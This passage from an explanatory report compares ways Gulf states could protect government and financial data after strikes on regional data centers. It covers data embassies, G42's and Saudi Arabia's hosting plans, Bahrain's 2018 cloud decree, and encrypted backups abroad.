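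### Emirati and Saudi plans

The UAE had started to discuss digital embassies before the strikes. On 19 January 2026, during the UAE president's visit to India, the two leaders told their officials to "explore the possibility" of establishing them between the countries, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement*. The Indian Prime Minister's Office's *List of outcomes* uses the same cautious language, and neither text commits anyone to build a site.

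EnterpriseAM's *How it works* describes an arrangement in which each country could host the other's data, but reports that the two sides still had to settle jurisdiction, access rights, security standards and how to handle disputes. The first phase of the wider computing partnership is not due to operate until 2028. There is no known signed agreement from 2026 to place Emirati data in India, or any other Gulf state's data in a foreign data embassy. Jeff Cooper, a cloud specialist whom EnterpriseAM interviewed after the strikes, called the idea "prescient" for government data but warned that such agreements take time to negotiate and ratify.

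Much of the Gulf's interest has been in hosting other countries' data. Two days after the UAE–India statement, Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reported that G42 wanted foreign states to use its infrastructure as a hedge against natural disasters and cybercrime. Under G42's model, as described by Computer Weekly, agreements between governments decide whose law applies, wherever the servers are. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, promised governments "full sovereign control" over their data. The strikes made this offer harder to sell because such control does not protect servers from drone attacks.

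G42's foreign sites might be more useful to the UAE itself. Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) reported on 2 March that the company was building data centers in Africa, Asia, Europe and the United States, often under agreements between governments. G42 had not planned them as a refuge from war. An Emirati ministry could rent space in one, but Emirati ownership alone would not make it a data embassy. A G42 data center in France is under French law unless France agrees otherwise.

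Saudi Arabia's plan is also to act as a host. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, which it opened for public comment in April 2025, proposes three kinds of site:

- In a private hub, only the guest country's law applies.
- In an extended hub, an operator runs services under the guest country's law for itself or its own users.
- In a virtual hub, a service provider stores foreign customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the customer names.

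The law was still a draft in January 2026, as Semafor reported, and Saudi Arabia is not known to have enacted it since. None of the three would give the country a copy of its own records abroad.

### Bahrain's decree for foreign customers

Since 2018, Bahrain has had a law that lets Bermuda apply its own law to data it stores in Bahrain. The Kingdom of Bahrain's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (2018) covers "Providing Cloud Computing Services to Foreign Parties". Its stated purpose is to encourage foreigners to use and invest in cloud services in Bahraini data centers, as Al Tamimi & Company's *Diplomatic immunity for data* explains. ComplexDiscovery reports that Swiss law can also apply to data in Bahrain and that Bahrain approves cloud providers individually.

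Andrew Fawcett, a partner at Al Tamimi, told EnterpriseAM that access to a foreign customer's data in a data embassy would require a final, binding order from a court or authority in the customer's country. A court or similar body in the host country would then check the order before the data center opened the files. If a Swiss company stored its accounts in Bahrain under the decree, for example, a Swiss court would decide whether to order access, and a Bahraini court or similar body would check that order.

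In March, the decree did not help Bahrain's own ministries, which needed a place abroad to store Bahraini data. It also did not protect foreign customers from the attack, whichever country's law applied to their files. It is not known whether any customer was using the decree in that region.

### Hosts and private operators

Nighat (2026), in *Data embassies*, argues that the model gives a state less independence than it appears to. A data embassy depends on the agreement, the stability of the host country and the goodwill of the private companies that run the equipment, and it fails if any one of these does. Even Estonia relied on Microsoft to help make the project technically workable, and on Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia for help with the cloud infrastructure. Saudi Arabia's plans involve Nvidia, Google and Oracle. A state that stops using an American cloud company at home might still depend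 on another one to run its data embassy.

The Tony Blair Institute accepts much of this. It warns that a host could apply pressure in small ways, such as slow approvals or extra compliance checks during a trade dispute, without openly breaking its promise. It is also unclear how anyone would respond if an enemy attacked a foreign state's data on the host's territory. A host might even hesitate to offer the space, since doing so could draw it into another country's war.

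Nighat's objection is strongest against running live services abroad. It is weaker against keeping a spare copy there, because a state that still has its records at home can survive the loss of the embassy. If the home site and the embassy each have a one in 20 chance of failing in a given year, and the causes are independent, both will fail in the same year once in 400 years on average. The causes would not be independent if the same company ran both sites and sanctions forced it to stop serving the state. The state can reduce that risk by using different suppliers, keeping the encryption keys itself and practicing a move to another site. A framework published in May 2026 by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain recommends independent audits, a log of every access request and a written exit plan. These terms are sensible, but the state has to get the host and the operator to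 accept them.

### How the answers compare

In the table, losing a region means that all of one provider's data centers in the country fail, as AWS's did in Bahrain. A nationwide attack also destroys other providers' sites, or the power and cables they need.

| Answer | Status | Loss of one zone | Loss of a region | Nationwide attack | Foreign legal demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign financial cloud in the UAE | Announced | Survives if it has a second site | Unaffected if another provider's region fails; its own sites are undisclosed | Probably fails | Fairly well protected |
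| Underground or scattered sites in the UAE | Proposed | Survives with a copy at another site | Survives with a copy at another provider's site | Better odds, no guarantee | Depends on who runs the site |
| Encrypted copy abroad, keys at home | Operating, where rules allow it | Data recoverable | Data recoverable | Data recoverable if enough keys survive | Content protected, but a court could block access |
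| Data embassy for a Gulf state | Proposed; Estonia's is operating | Data recoverable | Data recoverable | Data recoverable if the host and operator cooperate | Protected by the host's promise |
| Bahrain's 2018 decree | Law | No spare copy | No spare copy | No spare copy | The foreign customer's own law applies |

A government could combine these by running its main systems in scattered data centers at home and keeping an encrypted copy in a data embassy, with parts of the key in several places. The treaty would make it harder for the host to seize the copy, and the encryption would keep the contents secret if the host seized it anyway. For most regulated firms, an encrypted copy in an ordinary foreign data center would be simpler because it needs a regulator's permission rather than a treaty.

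The cost depends on how quickly the owner needs to restore service. Cooper pointed out that a standby system switched off until needed is cheaper than a second live system, but means some downtime. A land registry could probably be offline for a day, but a payment system could not.

Somebody must also have the authority to switch to the standby. The Tony Blair Institute recommends that governments decide before a crisis who has that authority and what conditions would trigger the switch. For a UAE bank, that would mean written permission, for example, to release its keys and run from Frankfurt once its home systems have been down for four hours.
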